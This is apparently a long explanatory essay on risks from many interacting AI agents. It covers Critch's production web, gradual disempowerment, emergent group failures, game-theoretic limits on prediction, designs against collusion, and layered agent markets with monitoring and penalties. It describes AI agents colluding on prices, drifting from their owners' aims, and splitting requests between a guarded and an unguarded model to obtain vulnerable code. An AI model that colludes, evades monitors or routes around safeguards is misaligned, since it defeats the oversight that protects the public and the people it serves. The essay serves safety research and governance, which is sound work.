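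Human expansion affected other species much as it would have if humans had planned it. People are a poor analogy for narrow AI agents, because they are generally capable and some of them, such as emperors, had very broad goals. But no one's plan covered the whole expansion. If something similar happened with AI, people could search for a collective agent and find none while the harm continued.

### Companies that need nobody outside

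Andrew Critch (2021), an AI researcher, described how this might happen in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The main story runs as follows:

1. Technology companies sell software that recommends more profitable business decisions. Managers find that it can do most of their own work.
2. Companies that automate less fall behind, so companies in nearly every industry adopt the software.
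3. Automated companies negotiate faster and trade more and more with one another. Those in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing become able to supply each other with everything they need. Critch calls this network a "production web".
4. One company develops software that can do engineering, including improvements to the management software. Within a few years, machines replace nearly all the staff, who leave with generous payments.
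5. Banks are too slow for the companies, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Goods are cheap and plentiful, which makes it hard to prove in court that anyone has suffered harm.
6. People eventually realise that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival. By then they depend on the companies' facilities, which are too well defended to shut down. Production slowly uses up or destroys farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

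Each company's objective is roughly to maximise production in its own industry. The objective has no limit on time or quantity, so it is broader than the goals of the furniture retailer's agents. Still, neither the individual companies nor the web as a whole aims to take control away from people.

Critch retold the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves and regulators demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the companies. Those countries' economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or lose importance. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that reaches the same result whoever carries out each step. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, explained that roles such as producer and consumer, and the structure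 of the market, account for the outcome better than the choices of particular firms.

Critch also described a war that nobody wants. Two countries each build a system to detect attacks and set it to retaliate with their full arsenal. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. The same thing can happen with people in charge of the launch, if they have orders to retaliate and the system gives them false information. This is a clearer example of harm without a broad goal than the production web, because both countries only wanted to deter an attack.

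Critch's everyday example of such a process is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going, and it doesn't matter who is in front. The example is slightly misleading because the walkers share an aim, and if the restaurant is closed they will look for another. A group can carry on after losing a member either because the others share an aim or because the same incentives act on whoever is left.

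### Does the story depend on misaligned systems?

An AI system is misaligned if it does not do what the people it works for want. Several readers of Critch's post objected that the production web contained many such systems. One of them, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, asked why the companies' own shareholders do so badly. Competition explains why automated companies produce and invest so much, but not what they do with the proceeds. A company that served its shareholders could compete just as hard and still spend its wealth on food and clean water when these ran short. Christiano considered it a textbook case of misalignment when a system keeps its board happy with each decision while drifting ever further from what the board really wants.

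Critch replied with a more detailed account of the drift. At first, each board holds regular meetings to correct its automated chief executive. The meetings slow the company down, so the board asks for fewer. The system may warn that its decisions will then suit the board less well, but the board goes ahead because its competitors are doing the same. Every board wishes they would all slow down, but they fail to reach a deal. In this version, the system follows its instructions, and the failure is in the bargaining between companies.

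Critch added that alignment comes in degrees, and that almost perfect alignment can have very different results from perfect alignment. Suppose each decision preserves 99.99% of what the owners value, and the losses multiply. After 10,000 decisions about 37% is left, and after a million almost nothing. This assumes that nobody corrects the drift, so the result depends on how hard corrections are. Another commenter suggested that if a small team could make them in a couple of days, the system was only slightly misaligned and competition caused most of the harm. If they would take a large share of the effort that went into training the system, misalignment is the main problem. The original story fits Christiano's reading better, because the companies' true objectives are opaque networks that developers tuned for productive business practices.

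The two also disagreed about how much competition hurts a company that cares about people. Christiano considered a company that reinvests 95% of its income while the average is 99%. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the company's share of it would have fallen by about half. The loss is smaller in a simple model where the growth rate is proportional to the share of income reinvested. In that model, the company would grow by a factor of 10,000^(95/99), or about 6,900, and keep 69% of its original share. But Critch's boards give up time as well as money, and a company that waits two days for approval may lose every deal that its competitors can close in a minute.

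Carl Shulman, another commenter, thought governments would step in. He reasoned that a few countries and companies control most of the AI industry, and that honest AI advisers would warn their leaders of the danger. Critch was less confident. He saw a 10% or greater chance that competing cultures would give up control step by step during this century until humanity died out, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power.

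Part of the exchange concerns whether the web would have a goal of its own. Critch suggested that the parts of rival institutions focused on production would cooperate so well that they overwhelmed the institutions they belonged to. Christiano asked how this would happen, since an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would fall behind. Critch answered that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both benefited. But that is ordinary trade, which doesn't require either monopoly to care about the web's total production.

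### Losing influence a little at a time

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) made a broader argument, covering governments and culture as well as companies. They argued that these systems mostly serve people because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because the systems need people. At the time, about 60% of American GDP went to labour, and consumer spending was about 70% of GDP. Workers and customers can't be neglected for long in an economy like that. If AI does the work, the systems will need people less, and people will lose much of their power to steer them.

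The same could happen to governments. A government that depends on taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, as is already true of some states that depend on oil revenue. It could also run its police and army without people who might refuse an order. An ideology that destroys its followers usually disappears with them, but it could survive if AI systems spread it.

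Each change makes the others harder to stop. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to lobby against limits on doing so. Some remedies create a similar problem. For example, if the state supports everyone who has lost their job, people come to rely on a state that no longer needs them. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people grow richer but have less and less say. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to meet basic needs.

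None of this requires any AI system to seek power or disobey its instructions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that involves many agents and is not caused by any single one.

### Would everyone lose control?

The researcher Tom Davidson replied in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the most convincing versions of the argument either rely on misaligned AI or leave a few people with enormous power. If machines do all the work, the income goes to the people who own them. Most of humanity might lose its influence, but the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would have strong reasons to keep theirs. They are few enough to negotiate with one another, and truthful AI could warn them if they were about to lose it. Davidson guessed that with alignment solved,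 all humans losing power was about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

Kulveit answered in the comments that formal power may not bring real control. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, although the king now has little say over how the government spends it. Government AI might likewise serve the institution rather than the person who leads it. Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I fought Parliament and was executed. The British example shows that a title can outlast the power that came with it, but not that powerful people would fail to notice or resist losing that power.

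Davidson then tried to build the best case for the other side. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies, in several rival blocs, sell systems that don't seek power but are somewhat misaligned. People who hand more over to these systems gain status over their neighbours, adopt beliefs that justify doing so, and come to prefer AI that plays down the danger. Countries can't agree to stop, because none will let a rival's AI inspect its systems closely enough to verify that it is complying. Eventually the systems divert more than 99% of the value they create to ends that people would consider worthless. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than expected but still thought it unlikely on such a scale.

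Corrigible AI, which lets people correct it, would make Christiano's kind of drift easier to reverse. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argued that it would solve the problem, but someone would still have to make the corrections. The boards Critch describes could correct their system and chose not to.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objected that in scenarios like Kulveit's every feedback loop pushes the same way, whereas people who feel threatened tend to organise. Expectations alone can change what happens. For example, depositors who expect a bank to fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money. Similarly, people who fear losing influence could push back long before they lose it. Kulveit and colleagues considered resistance but expected economic pressure to weaken it, in politics and culture too. We have no good way to measure whether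 resistance or economic pressure would be stronger, so Jedlička's objection makes gradual disempowerment harder to predict but doesn't rule it out.

### What a cap on electricity could reveal

If someone closes one route to an outcome, a collective agent should find another, while an undirected process should settle wherever the new incentives lead. But incentives often lead around obstacles too. In Critch's story about banks, companies did business in countries with looser rules simply because it was profitable. Anyone who saw only that the companies had got round the rules might wrongly conclude that the web of companies had a plan.

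Suppose ten automated companies each make 100,000 chairs a year and sell them at a fixed world price for a profit of $8 per chair. A government then caps the electricity they can use, so that together they can make only 500,000 chairs at home instead of a million. The table shows what we should expect in three situations, each with only one way around the cap.

| Way around the cap | Ten companies, each seeking its own profit | One agent seeking the most total profit | One agent seeking the most production |
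|---|---|---|---|
| Make the other chairs abroad for $5 more each | They do, and earn $3 per chair | It does | It does |
| Make the other chairs abroad for $10 more each | They make half as many chairs | It makes half as many chairs | It makes them all, losing $2 on each one made abroad |
| Pay $2 million for a campaign that would lift the cap for a year | None pays, because each would gain only $400,000 | It pays, because it gains $4 million | It pays |

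We learn nothing from a move abroad for $5 a chair, because everyone would do it. At $10 a chair, only an agent that wanted production for its own sake would carry on. It would lose $1 million on the foreign chairs, which it could cover with the $4 million it still earns at home. We can use the campaign to tell a group that acts as a unit from ten companies that don't, whichever of the two goals the group has.

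The most informative restrictions are therefore those that no member can profitably get around by itself. The furniture retailer's agents faced one when the new timber supplier appeared, and they accepted the loss of market share. If a group keeps overcoming such restrictions, by a different method each time and at a cost to some of its members, a shared aim becomes a much better explanation than separate incentives. Another possible explanation is that companies bear such costs for their own later profits, as in tacit collusion. The ten companies could also form a trade association and pay $200,000 each towards the campaign, in which case they would be acting as one agent, but only to lift the cap.

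### Choosing a remedy

If the ten companies are only following their incentives, a cap should work as long as there is no profitable way around it, which is a hard condition to meet. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value a restriction gives up, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and that countries which restrict AI alone may fall behind the others. They therefore expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. But if enough countries enforced the cap to make evasion unprofitable, companies that only follow their incentives would not resist it.

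A collective agent that wanted production would keep looking for ways around a production cap. It might accept losses for years, or pay to weaken the agency that enforces the cap. To stop it, people would have to break the links that hold the group together or change its goal, because it would respond to each closed route by looking for another.

Mistaking an undirected process for an agent leads to the opposite error. If a government shuts down the company that uses the most electricity, its competitors will take over its customers and soon need the electricity it used. Critch would try to reduce the competitive pressure and give companies better ways to cooperate. Critch also wants each AI system to have strong preferences against pushing people aside, and sees the two approaches as complementary. If Christiano is right that the production web depends on misaligned systems, aligning each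 system would remove most of the danger even if competition stayed fierce.

### When selection produces something like a goal

Competition has no aim, but groups of companies that survive it may seem determined to reach a particular outcome. Critch compares competitive pressure to a control loop that keeps production on course by eliminating slower producers.

Suppose there are 1,000 groups of companies that make chairs, each with its own fixed habits. Some always move abroad when a rule gets in the way, some always lobby, and some always share their losses. A new restriction bankrupts four out of five groups and spares those whose habits happen to suit it. Two later restrictions of different kinds each bankrupt four out of five of the remaining groups. If surviving one restriction doesn't change a group's chance of surviving the next, about eight groups will be left. Those groups will have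 kept making chairs through all three restrictions, and someone who hadn't seen the others fail could easily believe that the survivors had the goal of producing chairs.

A fourth restriction that differed from the earlier ones would help to show whether the eight groups had a goal or just lucky habits. If they had just been lucky, only one or two should survive it. If most survived, selection had probably favoured groups that can work out a new response when an old one fails. Those groups would have a goal by Dennett's standard, because assuming they had one would correctly predict how they dealt with an obstacle they had never met.

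## Why is the joint behaviour so hard to model?

Even someone who knew the habits of every company in the eight surviving groups might not be able to predict how the groups would respond to a fourth restriction. AI agents pose the same problem. Developers can test a pricing agent thoroughly by itself, but its behaviour in a group also depends on which agents it meets, what they have learned and how they predict it will act.

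### Safe parts can make an unsafe whole

*Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues, 2024) traces unwanted group behaviour to the way designers divide up a task. A designer starts with a global specification of what the whole system should do. An agent usually can't work from this directly, because it sees only part of the system and controls only its own actions. The designer therefore gives each agent a local specification, which only approximates its share of the global one. Training adds a second approximation, since agents rarely learn to meet their specifications perfectly. But even if every agent met its local specification, the group could still fail the global one.

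In one of the researchers' two test environments, two agents start in rooms joined by a single doorway, and each has to reach a target on the other side. Every step loses an agent 1 point and reaching the target earns it 50, so an agent that gets there in 11 steps scores 39. The researchers trained each agent alone, and each learned the shortest route. But both start at the same distance from the doorway, so when they run together they arrive at the same moment and block each other. The program stops them after 30 steps, so each scores −30.

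Each agent followed its own specification, which didn't account for anyone else using the doorway. The researchers resolved this deadlock by sending one agent to an extra spot first, which delayed it by two steps but let both reach their targets within 13 steps. However, they designed this fix after seeing the deadlock. They could also compare the result with a complete global specification, which they admit designers may not have in practice. The furniture retailer, for instance, never specified that its agents should leave the other shops in business.

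A group can also have a dangerous ability that separate checks of its members would miss. Suppose the advertising agent can look up customers' addresses, and the pricing agent can see when customers will be away and unable to take deliveries. Together they can list empty houses, which neither could do alone. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves the general point using two harmless capabilities and a forbidden one that requires both. The proof is deliberately simple, and Spera notes that computer security researchers have studied the same effect for decades. In 900 recorded runs from public tests of AI tool use, 42.6% included a step that needed several capabilities at once. This figure does not measure how often such combinations are dangerous.

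Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which two AI models were dangerous in combination. The researchers split requests for vulnerable computer code between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model without them. Each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, but together they succeeded 43% of the time.

Spera also offers a way to check combinations. A program starts with everything the members can do, adds whatever those abilities make possible together, and repeats this until it finds nothing new. This is fast even for large systems. Spera's company has a provisional patent on the method, so it has an interest in the method's success. The method needs a complete list of the rules for combining abilities. Designers can write such a list for a booking system, but nobody can list everything that two language models might do with each other's messages.

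*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a system's safety depends mainly on how its agents are connected. It reports that changing the order in which agents gave their views could change the result dramatically, and that early judgements spread whether or not they were correct. But the agents themselves also matter a great deal. Srinivasan and colleagues organised all their sepsis teams in the same way, yet the gap between teams and single agents was small for some models and very large for others.

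### Too many combinations to check

Ten agents with two options each have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible joint choices, and every extra agent doubles that number. If the ten agents choose ten times, there are about 10³⁰ possible histories. Thirty agents can form over a billion different coalitions, because each agent can be in or out. The 1,200 agents on the July message board made up 719,400 pairs. Checking every pair for one minute each would take about 500 days without a break. The investigators had six days and more messages than they could read.

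Joint behaviour is even harder to model when each player has more options. To describe a game fully, a modeller has to state what each player receives from every combination of actions. For ten players with ten actions each, this takes 100 billion numbers, as Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) point out in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*.

Often, though, a model doesn't need this much detail. If ten interchangeable agents each choose between two options, only the number choosing each option matters, which reduces 1,024 possibilities to 11. Economists can predict that a tax on timber will raise the price of chairs without modelling every shopper. Hammond and colleagues suggest drawing on mean-field games, a branch of mathematics in which each agent responds to the behaviour of the whole population instead of to particular individuals.

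These coarse models work well when differences between individuals cancel out. Suppose 1,200 agents each choose between two timber suppliers with even odds. If they choose independently, the share that picks the first supplier has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of only 1.4 percentage points. But if any two agents' choices have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation rises to about 16 points, and adding more agents barely reduces it. Copies of one base model could easily make choices this correlated, as the experiments on shared services and traffic suggest.

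Coarse models can also miss the influence of a single agent. In July, most of the agents on the message board turned to Hugging Face because one of them had found a way in. A model of the average agent would have left out that discovery.

### Several outcomes can be stable

Even a complete description of the agents and their incentives may not determine what they will do. For example, the two furniture shops sell identical chairs, which cost the shops $10 each, and the selling price in dollars is 100 minus the total number they stock. If they compete, each stocks 30 chairs. But both can also keep to a lower number if each expects that stocking more would lead both to stock 30 in the next round.

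| Chairs stocked by each shop | Price | Profit per shop | Most a shop could gain by stocking more for one round | Loss in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $40 | $900 | $0 | $0 |
| 28 | $44 | $952 | $9 | $52 |
| 26 | $48 | $988 | $36 | $88 |
| 25 | $50 | $1,000 | $56 | $100 |

Each row is an equilibrium as long as the shops care enough about the next round, because the loss then outweighs the gain. The costs and customers are the same in every row, so whether chairs sell for $40 or $50 depends on what the shops expect of each other.

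The number of equilibria can grow quickly. If ten separate pairs of agents each have to agree on one of two file formats, there are 1,024 stable combinations. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) write that this multiplicity appears to have "no principled, computationally feasible remedy".

Experiments can sometimes show which equilibrium a group of agents will reach when theory allows several. In Flint Ashery and colleagues' letter game, Q and M were equally good choices, but every group of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M, so someone who had run a few groups could have predicted the rest. That prediction would not hold for every model, since some Claude groups settled on Q, and developers might have to repeat the experiment after each update. For some safety questions, it may be enough to show that every equilibrium is acceptable, without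 predicting which one will occur.

### Each agent learns while the others change

Suppose the retailer's advertising agent gets the most visits by promoting a product that the rival shop isn't promoting, while the rival's agent does best by promoting the same product as the retailer. Both start with chairs. The retailer's agent switches to tables and the rival follows. The retailer's agent then goes back to chairs and the rival follows again. If each keeps responding to the other's last move, they repeat this cycle forever. There is an equilibrium in which each agent chooses by tossing its own coin, but they never reach it.

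A single agent can learn by trial and error because what worked yesterday usually still works today. In a group, each agent's learning changes the problem the others are trying to solve. Hammond and colleagues note that Q-learning, the method used in Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs, is guaranteed to find the best policy for a single agent under modest conditions. With several agents, it can cycle instead.

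Sanders and colleagues studied how often players' strategies settle down as they learn. They generated games with random payoffs, which stayed fixed while the players learned. In each round, players became more likely to choose actions that would have earned high payoffs in the past, with recent rounds counting more. In some games, play settled at a single outcome or at one of several. In others, it repeated a cycle or became chaotic, so that a tiny difference at the start led to a completely different course of play. In one chaotic three-player game, the probability of a given action varied by a factor of up to 10²⁰.

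Chaos was more likely when players had conflicting interests and long memories. When their interests were aligned, long memories tended to lead to one of several stable outcomes instead. With more players, learning reliably led to a single outcome under a narrower range of conditions, and this range appeared to shrink to nothing as the number of players grew without limit.

*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2023) gives a more hopeful result for games that have at least one equilibrium in which nobody chooses at random, which the advertising example lacks. Each player follows a simple learning rule: it sometimes switches to its best response to what the others just did, and otherwise repeats its last action. This rule eventually leads to an equilibrium in nearly all such games, and the share of exceptions shrinks exponentially as players are added.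 The paper doesn't address how long this takes.

The two results differ partly because they concern different kinds of game. Johnston and colleagues' theorem requires many more players than options per player, while Sanders and colleagues' calculation assumes a very large number of options. Language-model agents can send each other almost any message, so their situation is more like the second case. But both studies used games drawn at random, and real markets have more structure. Calvano and colleagues' programs settled into stable behaviour, although only after hundreds of thousands of rounds. As of early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no chaotic learning among the most advanced AI systems.

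Unstable behaviour can still do harm before it settles. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that fast trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it. The authorities limited the damage by briefly halting trading, which did not require them to predict what each program would do.

### Some predictions take too long to compute

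John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with a finite number of players and actions has an equilibrium, provided that players may choose at random, but finding one can be much harder. A method is called efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Biggar and colleagues explain that no efficient method can find an equilibrium in every game, or even in every two-player game, unless efficient methods exist for the whole class of problems known as PPAD, and nobody has found them.

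Settling for a rough answer may not help. In *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) studied games with payoffs between 0 and 1, and accepted any set of strategies in which no player could gain more than a fixed amount by switching. Every set qualifies if that amount is 1, but for any smaller amount, even 0.99, no efficient method can find a qualifying set once the game has enough players. The problem remains hard even if a fixed share of the players are allowed to exceed the limit.

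This result depends on an unproven conjecture about how long PPAD problems take to solve. In 2026, preprints by OpenAI and Anthropic's Claude reported disproofs of a better-known conjecture of the same kind, but Deng and colleagues note that those results don't directly contradict the conjecture they rely on. Another OpenAI preprint reports a proof of a different PPAD conjecture. Together with earlier work, that proof would imply that it is hard to find strategies that nearly satisfy almost all agents, even when each agent has two options and interacts directly with only three others.

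Economists have often argued that players will eventually reach an equilibrium, even if nobody can calculate it. But *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) proved that in some games no learning process reliably leads to the equilibria. Biggar and colleagues point out that the proof uses an unusual type of game and a strict definition of success. In most games, suitable learning rules exist. The simplest is to move straight towards an equilibrium, but a player would have to find it first. The researchers conjecture that every rule that works in all games has steps that are too hard to compute, but this remains open.

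Joint behaviour is still hard to model when agents share a goal but each sees only part of the situation. In 2002, Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved, without relying on any unproven conjecture, that finding the best plan for such a team is far harder than planning for a single agent that sees everything, even when the team has only two members. This is because a plan has to cover everything an agent might observe.

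| Steps | Situations a plan must cover | Possible plans for one agent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 128 |
| 5 | 31 | About 2 billion |
| 10 | 1,023 | About 10³⁰⁸ |

With two agents, each plan for one can be paired with each plan for the other, which already gives more than four billion billion pairs at five steps.

These results all concern the worst case, and typical cases may be much easier. Johnston and colleagues give the example of the simplex algorithm, a standard method for problems such as dividing limited materials between products. It is very slow on some specially built problems but usually fast in practice.

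The agents also face the same limits as the people studying them. If nobody can compute the best joint plan, a team of agents probably isn't following it, so we don't need to compute it to predict what they will do. We need to know how they make decisions, and we can learn that by running them. Running 1,200 agents for a day takes 1,200 agent-days of computing. That may be expensive, but the computing required doesn't grow exponentially with the number of agents.

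### New members and untested mixtures

A simulation can include only the agents its designers know about. On an open network, anyone can add an agent, replace the model behind one or start a thousand copies. Suppose 20 companies each sell one type of shopping agent. There are then 15,504 possible groups of five different types, and a twenty-first type would add 4,845 more.

In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that developers built and tested AI systems in isolation, although the systems would soon interact. Researchers have since tested many groups of agents, including those in the sepsis and clinic experiments, but usually with a fixed number of agents in chosen roles. OpenAI had meant its agents to work separately in July, so testing one agent alone would have shown little about the message board. Agents running on a different model later used material from the first group, which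 changed the mix of agents again.

Common technical standards help unfamiliar agents connect. Sifakis, a computer scientist, argues in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) that these standards let agents communicate but don't determine what they should communicate or make their interactions reliable. The standards do make some behaviour easier to predict, much as traffic rules help drivers who have never met. Developers can also test an agent with a varied sample of partners instead of every possible group. This works best for problems that appear in many groups, and worst for harmful combinations that are rare or deliberately assembled.

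### How well do simulations match real groups?

Rare failures are hard to catch even when the simulation is accurate. If a group does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, then 300 runs will miss it about 74% of the time. Hammond and colleagues consider it too costly to simulate a large population of the most advanced agents. They suggest training smaller models to stand in for these agents in a limited setting. Researchers would have to check such stand-ins carefully, because in the sepsis experiments the most capable model had by far the largest gap between teams and single agents.

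Lee and colleagues propose a science of AI agent societies in which researchers can adjust one feature of a group at a time, such as how many actions the agents may take or how often someone audits them. This research plan has not yet produced a tested model. One of the largest simulations they review had 10,000 agents and reproduced the political polarisation seen in human societies. But its agents had cooperative aims and followed rules the designers had fixed in advance.

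Moltbook is a real social network with a large population of AI agents, but its public records don't show which posts the agents decided to write and which their users told them to write. The agents' instructions are also mostly hidden. A simulation could therefore reproduce the pattern of posts on Moltbook and still be wrong about what caused it.

Other proposals are at a similarly early stage. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* draws on biology, psychology and sociology to suggest how groups could gain abilities that their members lack, but says such a theory is unlikely to solve current risks immediately. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) presents two detailed scenarios. In one, agents that trade electricity copy each other, collude or make prices chaotic. In the other, agents that handle social welfare begin to score people without being asked to.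 The scenarios draw on published research, but the researchers did not observe them in real systems. The paper describes work on such risks as only beginning.

Pricing software has come closest to a real test, because margins at German petrol stations rose, as Calvano and colleagues' simulations would suggest. But this supports only the direction of the effect. Researchers can't check its size against the simulations without knowing what a monopolist would have earned from those stations.

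## How could a group's aims be kept narrow?

A brief automatic pause in trading helped stop the 2010 crash, even though nobody could predict what each program would do next. People could restrain groups of AI agents in a similar way, but they would first have to notice that a group needed restraining.

### Signs of ability and signs of an aim

Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for three signs that general ability is emerging in a network of agents:

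- Groups solve harder and harder tasks that none of their members can solve alone.
- New collaborations produce new abilities at a faster rate.
- Stable, heavily used connections form among particular agents.

Checking for the first sign means comparing a group with its best member on the same task. *Superminds Test* (2026) defines collective intelligence by this comparison. Total scores can mislead, because a group can outscore its best member without any agent helping another to do something new. If the retailer's buying agent can do 60 of 100 test tasks and the pricing agent can do 30 others, the pair can do 90 just by giving each task to the right agent.

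Tomašev and colleagues would be more concerned about a sudden jump in a group's ability if the group were also gathering resources and coordinating more closely. They also suggest tracking trends, because a group's ability may grow too gradually to cross any obvious threshold. Groups are hard to track because owners can delete, restart or copy the agents in them.

All three signs measure what a group can do. The retailer's agents would show the same signs whether they had learned to launch a new range of chairs together or to drive other shops out of business. To find out what a group is aiming at, a monitor would have to propose an aim, use it to predict how the group will respond to some change, and then check the prediction. Offering the retailer's agents cheaper timber without an exclusive contract was a test of this kind.

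Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using their framework in this way on groups of language-model agents, alongside existing measures of how goal-directed a single agent is. However, their models describe agents whose strategies have settled, so they would be a poor fit for a group like the one in July 2026, in which most agents changed course within hours.

### Making collusion difficult

Drexler argued in 2019 that designers can prevent AI systems from colluding by controlling how the systems differ, what they know and how they interact. He was mainly thinking of very capable question-answering systems that might give deceptive answers. His later restatement, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, adds limits on communication.

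| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when | What designers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems need to take part | Many need to take part | Have several systems propose competing answers |
| It works even if some refuse | It fails unless all take part | Add critics, any of which can expose a bad answer |
| The systems have similar histories and objectives | They differ | Give proposers and critics opposing objectives |
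| Any system can contact any other | Information flows through a few channels | Connect only the parts that need each other's results |
| Decisions repeat and everyone can see them | Each system decides once and sees little | Use fixed models with no memory of earlier tasks |
| Everyone knows the whole situation | Important knowledge is missing | Give each system only what its task requires |

For large projects, Drexler would also divide up the orchestrator's job. AI systems would compete to propose plans, and people would choose a plan with advice from other competing systems. Specialised agents would carry out the steps while separate systems checked budgets and progress. No single system would then set the aim, assign the work and also judge the results. The limits on memory and communication would also make a broad goal less likely to arise through shared records or hand-offs.

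The critics offer much less protection if they are alike. For example, a deceptive plan might work only if 20 critics all stay silent, when each has a 10% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the plan succeeds 12% of the time. If the 20 critics are copies of only four models, and copies always act alike, it succeeds 66% of the time.

Systems from different developers may not differ enough either, since developers train them on similar data. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language models run competing firms that each sold the same two products. They rated how far the firms divided the market between them on a scale from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion). Pairs from different developers averaged 3.2, compared with 3.0 for pairs running the same model.

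Using systems from different developers therefore gave no protection in this market, but most of Drexler's other conditions were missing. There were only two firms, both wanted profit, each could see the other's past choices, and neither gained anything by exposing the other. Larger differences between systems may matter more. In the pricing experiments, a language model and a much simpler Q-learning program did not sustain high prices together, although they had little time to learn.

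Another worry is that very capable systems might coordinate without communicating, by predicting one another as Kundu and colleagues' models did. Drexler replied that such systems would also work out that different systems exist, including some whose job is to catch them, and would see that collusion was risky. His answer is reasonable if the systems really do differ, which still needs to be tested.

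Drexler's limits do little harm when a system can answer a question in one go, but they make long projects much harder. Carlini's agents could not have built their compiler without a shared codebase, and a group chat helped the sepsis teams catch more cases. But the clinic teams did better without messages, so designers can't assume that every channel is useful.

### Agent markets with several layers of defence

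Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to work together over long periods and want them to do so inside controlled markets. They propose four layers of defence, each of which could weaken some of the links that might turn narrow goals into a broad one.

| Layer | Main safeguards | Links it could weaken | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market design | Controlled access to the outside world, restricted contact between agents, taxes on harmful side effects, automatic halts | Orchestrators, shared records, prices | Agents can do less useful work |
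| Safety of each agent | Entry tests, alignment, shutdown that also covers delegated work | Copies, hand-offs | Safer agents may be slower and more expensive |
| Monitoring | Live tracking, independent human overseers, attempts to provoke failures in whole groups | Any link, once someone detects a problem | Agents may act faster than people can check |
| Regulation | Legal liability, insurance, limits on concentrated computing power | Orchestrators that control many agents | Someone could capture the central authorities |

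The market rules are the most detailed part of the proposal. For example, an agent that can run code could call one that holds private data only through a slow, monitored gateway. The gateway could stop the retailer's agents from combining customers' addresses with the dates when they will be away. Agents would also put down a deposit before taking on a high-stakes task, and lose it if an independent AI overseer found that they had acted maliciously or negligently.

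Some safeguards apply to particular links between agents. An agent that filled a shared database with repetitive text would pay a fee, because the text makes the database less useful for others. Every agent, including those created by other agents, would have a permanent identity tied to its legal owner, which would make hand-offs easier to trace. A sudden rise in transactions could trigger a halt, first for a few agents and then for the whole market if necessary.

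Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that several layers of safeguards help only if they fail for different reasons. If four layers each miss one harmful plan in ten, and their failures are independent, only one plan in 10,000 gets past all four. But if one plan in 100 exploits a weakness that all the layers share, at least one in 100 gets through. The central infrastructure would be a shared weakness, because anyone who captured it could switch off or misuse several safeguards at once.

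Isolating the market creates what Tomašev and colleagues call the leakage problem. The agents' work is valuable because it affects the outside world, but every channel that lets it do so could also let harm out. People could approve important actions, but a capable group might manipulate these people or send them far more requests than they can read. Designers can also overlook a channel, as OpenAI did with the software store where its agents left messages.

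Competition could also weaken the scheme, because safety checks take time and computing power, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues propose certifying safe agents, hoping customers will pay more for them, but customers often can't judge the risks of a complex task beforehand. Many of the proposed measures still need development, and the researchers recommend starting with prototypes for narrow uses.

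Market rules also do little about a broad goal that every copy of a model picked up in training. The scheme relies on the second layer to deal with that, so it depends on methods for aligning individual systems.

### Public rules with penalties

In a companion paper, also titled *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) describe the framework that the experiment with competing firms tested. They present it as an answer to Tomašev and colleagues' call for ways to govern groups of agents. They worry that agents that each behave well alone can still drift into collusion, so they want to make following the rules the most profitable choice.

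The rules are set out in a public "governance graph" that lists the states an agent can be in, the evidence that moves it from one state to another, and the consequences. In the experiment, a firm could be active, warned, fined or suspended, and it could earn back its good standing. One program looked for evidence of collusion. Another applied only the penalties in the published rules and kept a permanent record.

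Penalties should deter firms that care only about profit if

p × S ≥ extra profit from colluding

where p is the chance that the evidence leads to a penalty and S is the penalty's expected cost. The two furniture shops each earned an extra $100 a round by stocking 25 chairs instead of 30. With a 20% chance of a penalty, it would have to cost at least $500 to deter them. With a 5% chance, it would have to cost $2,000.

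Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions. Some firms had no rules against collusion, some had a written ban in their instructions, and some faced the full system of penalties. Fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, depending on the firm's record. The researchers ran each condition 90 times, 15 for each of six pairs of models.

| | No rules | Written ban | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
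| Average collusion rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
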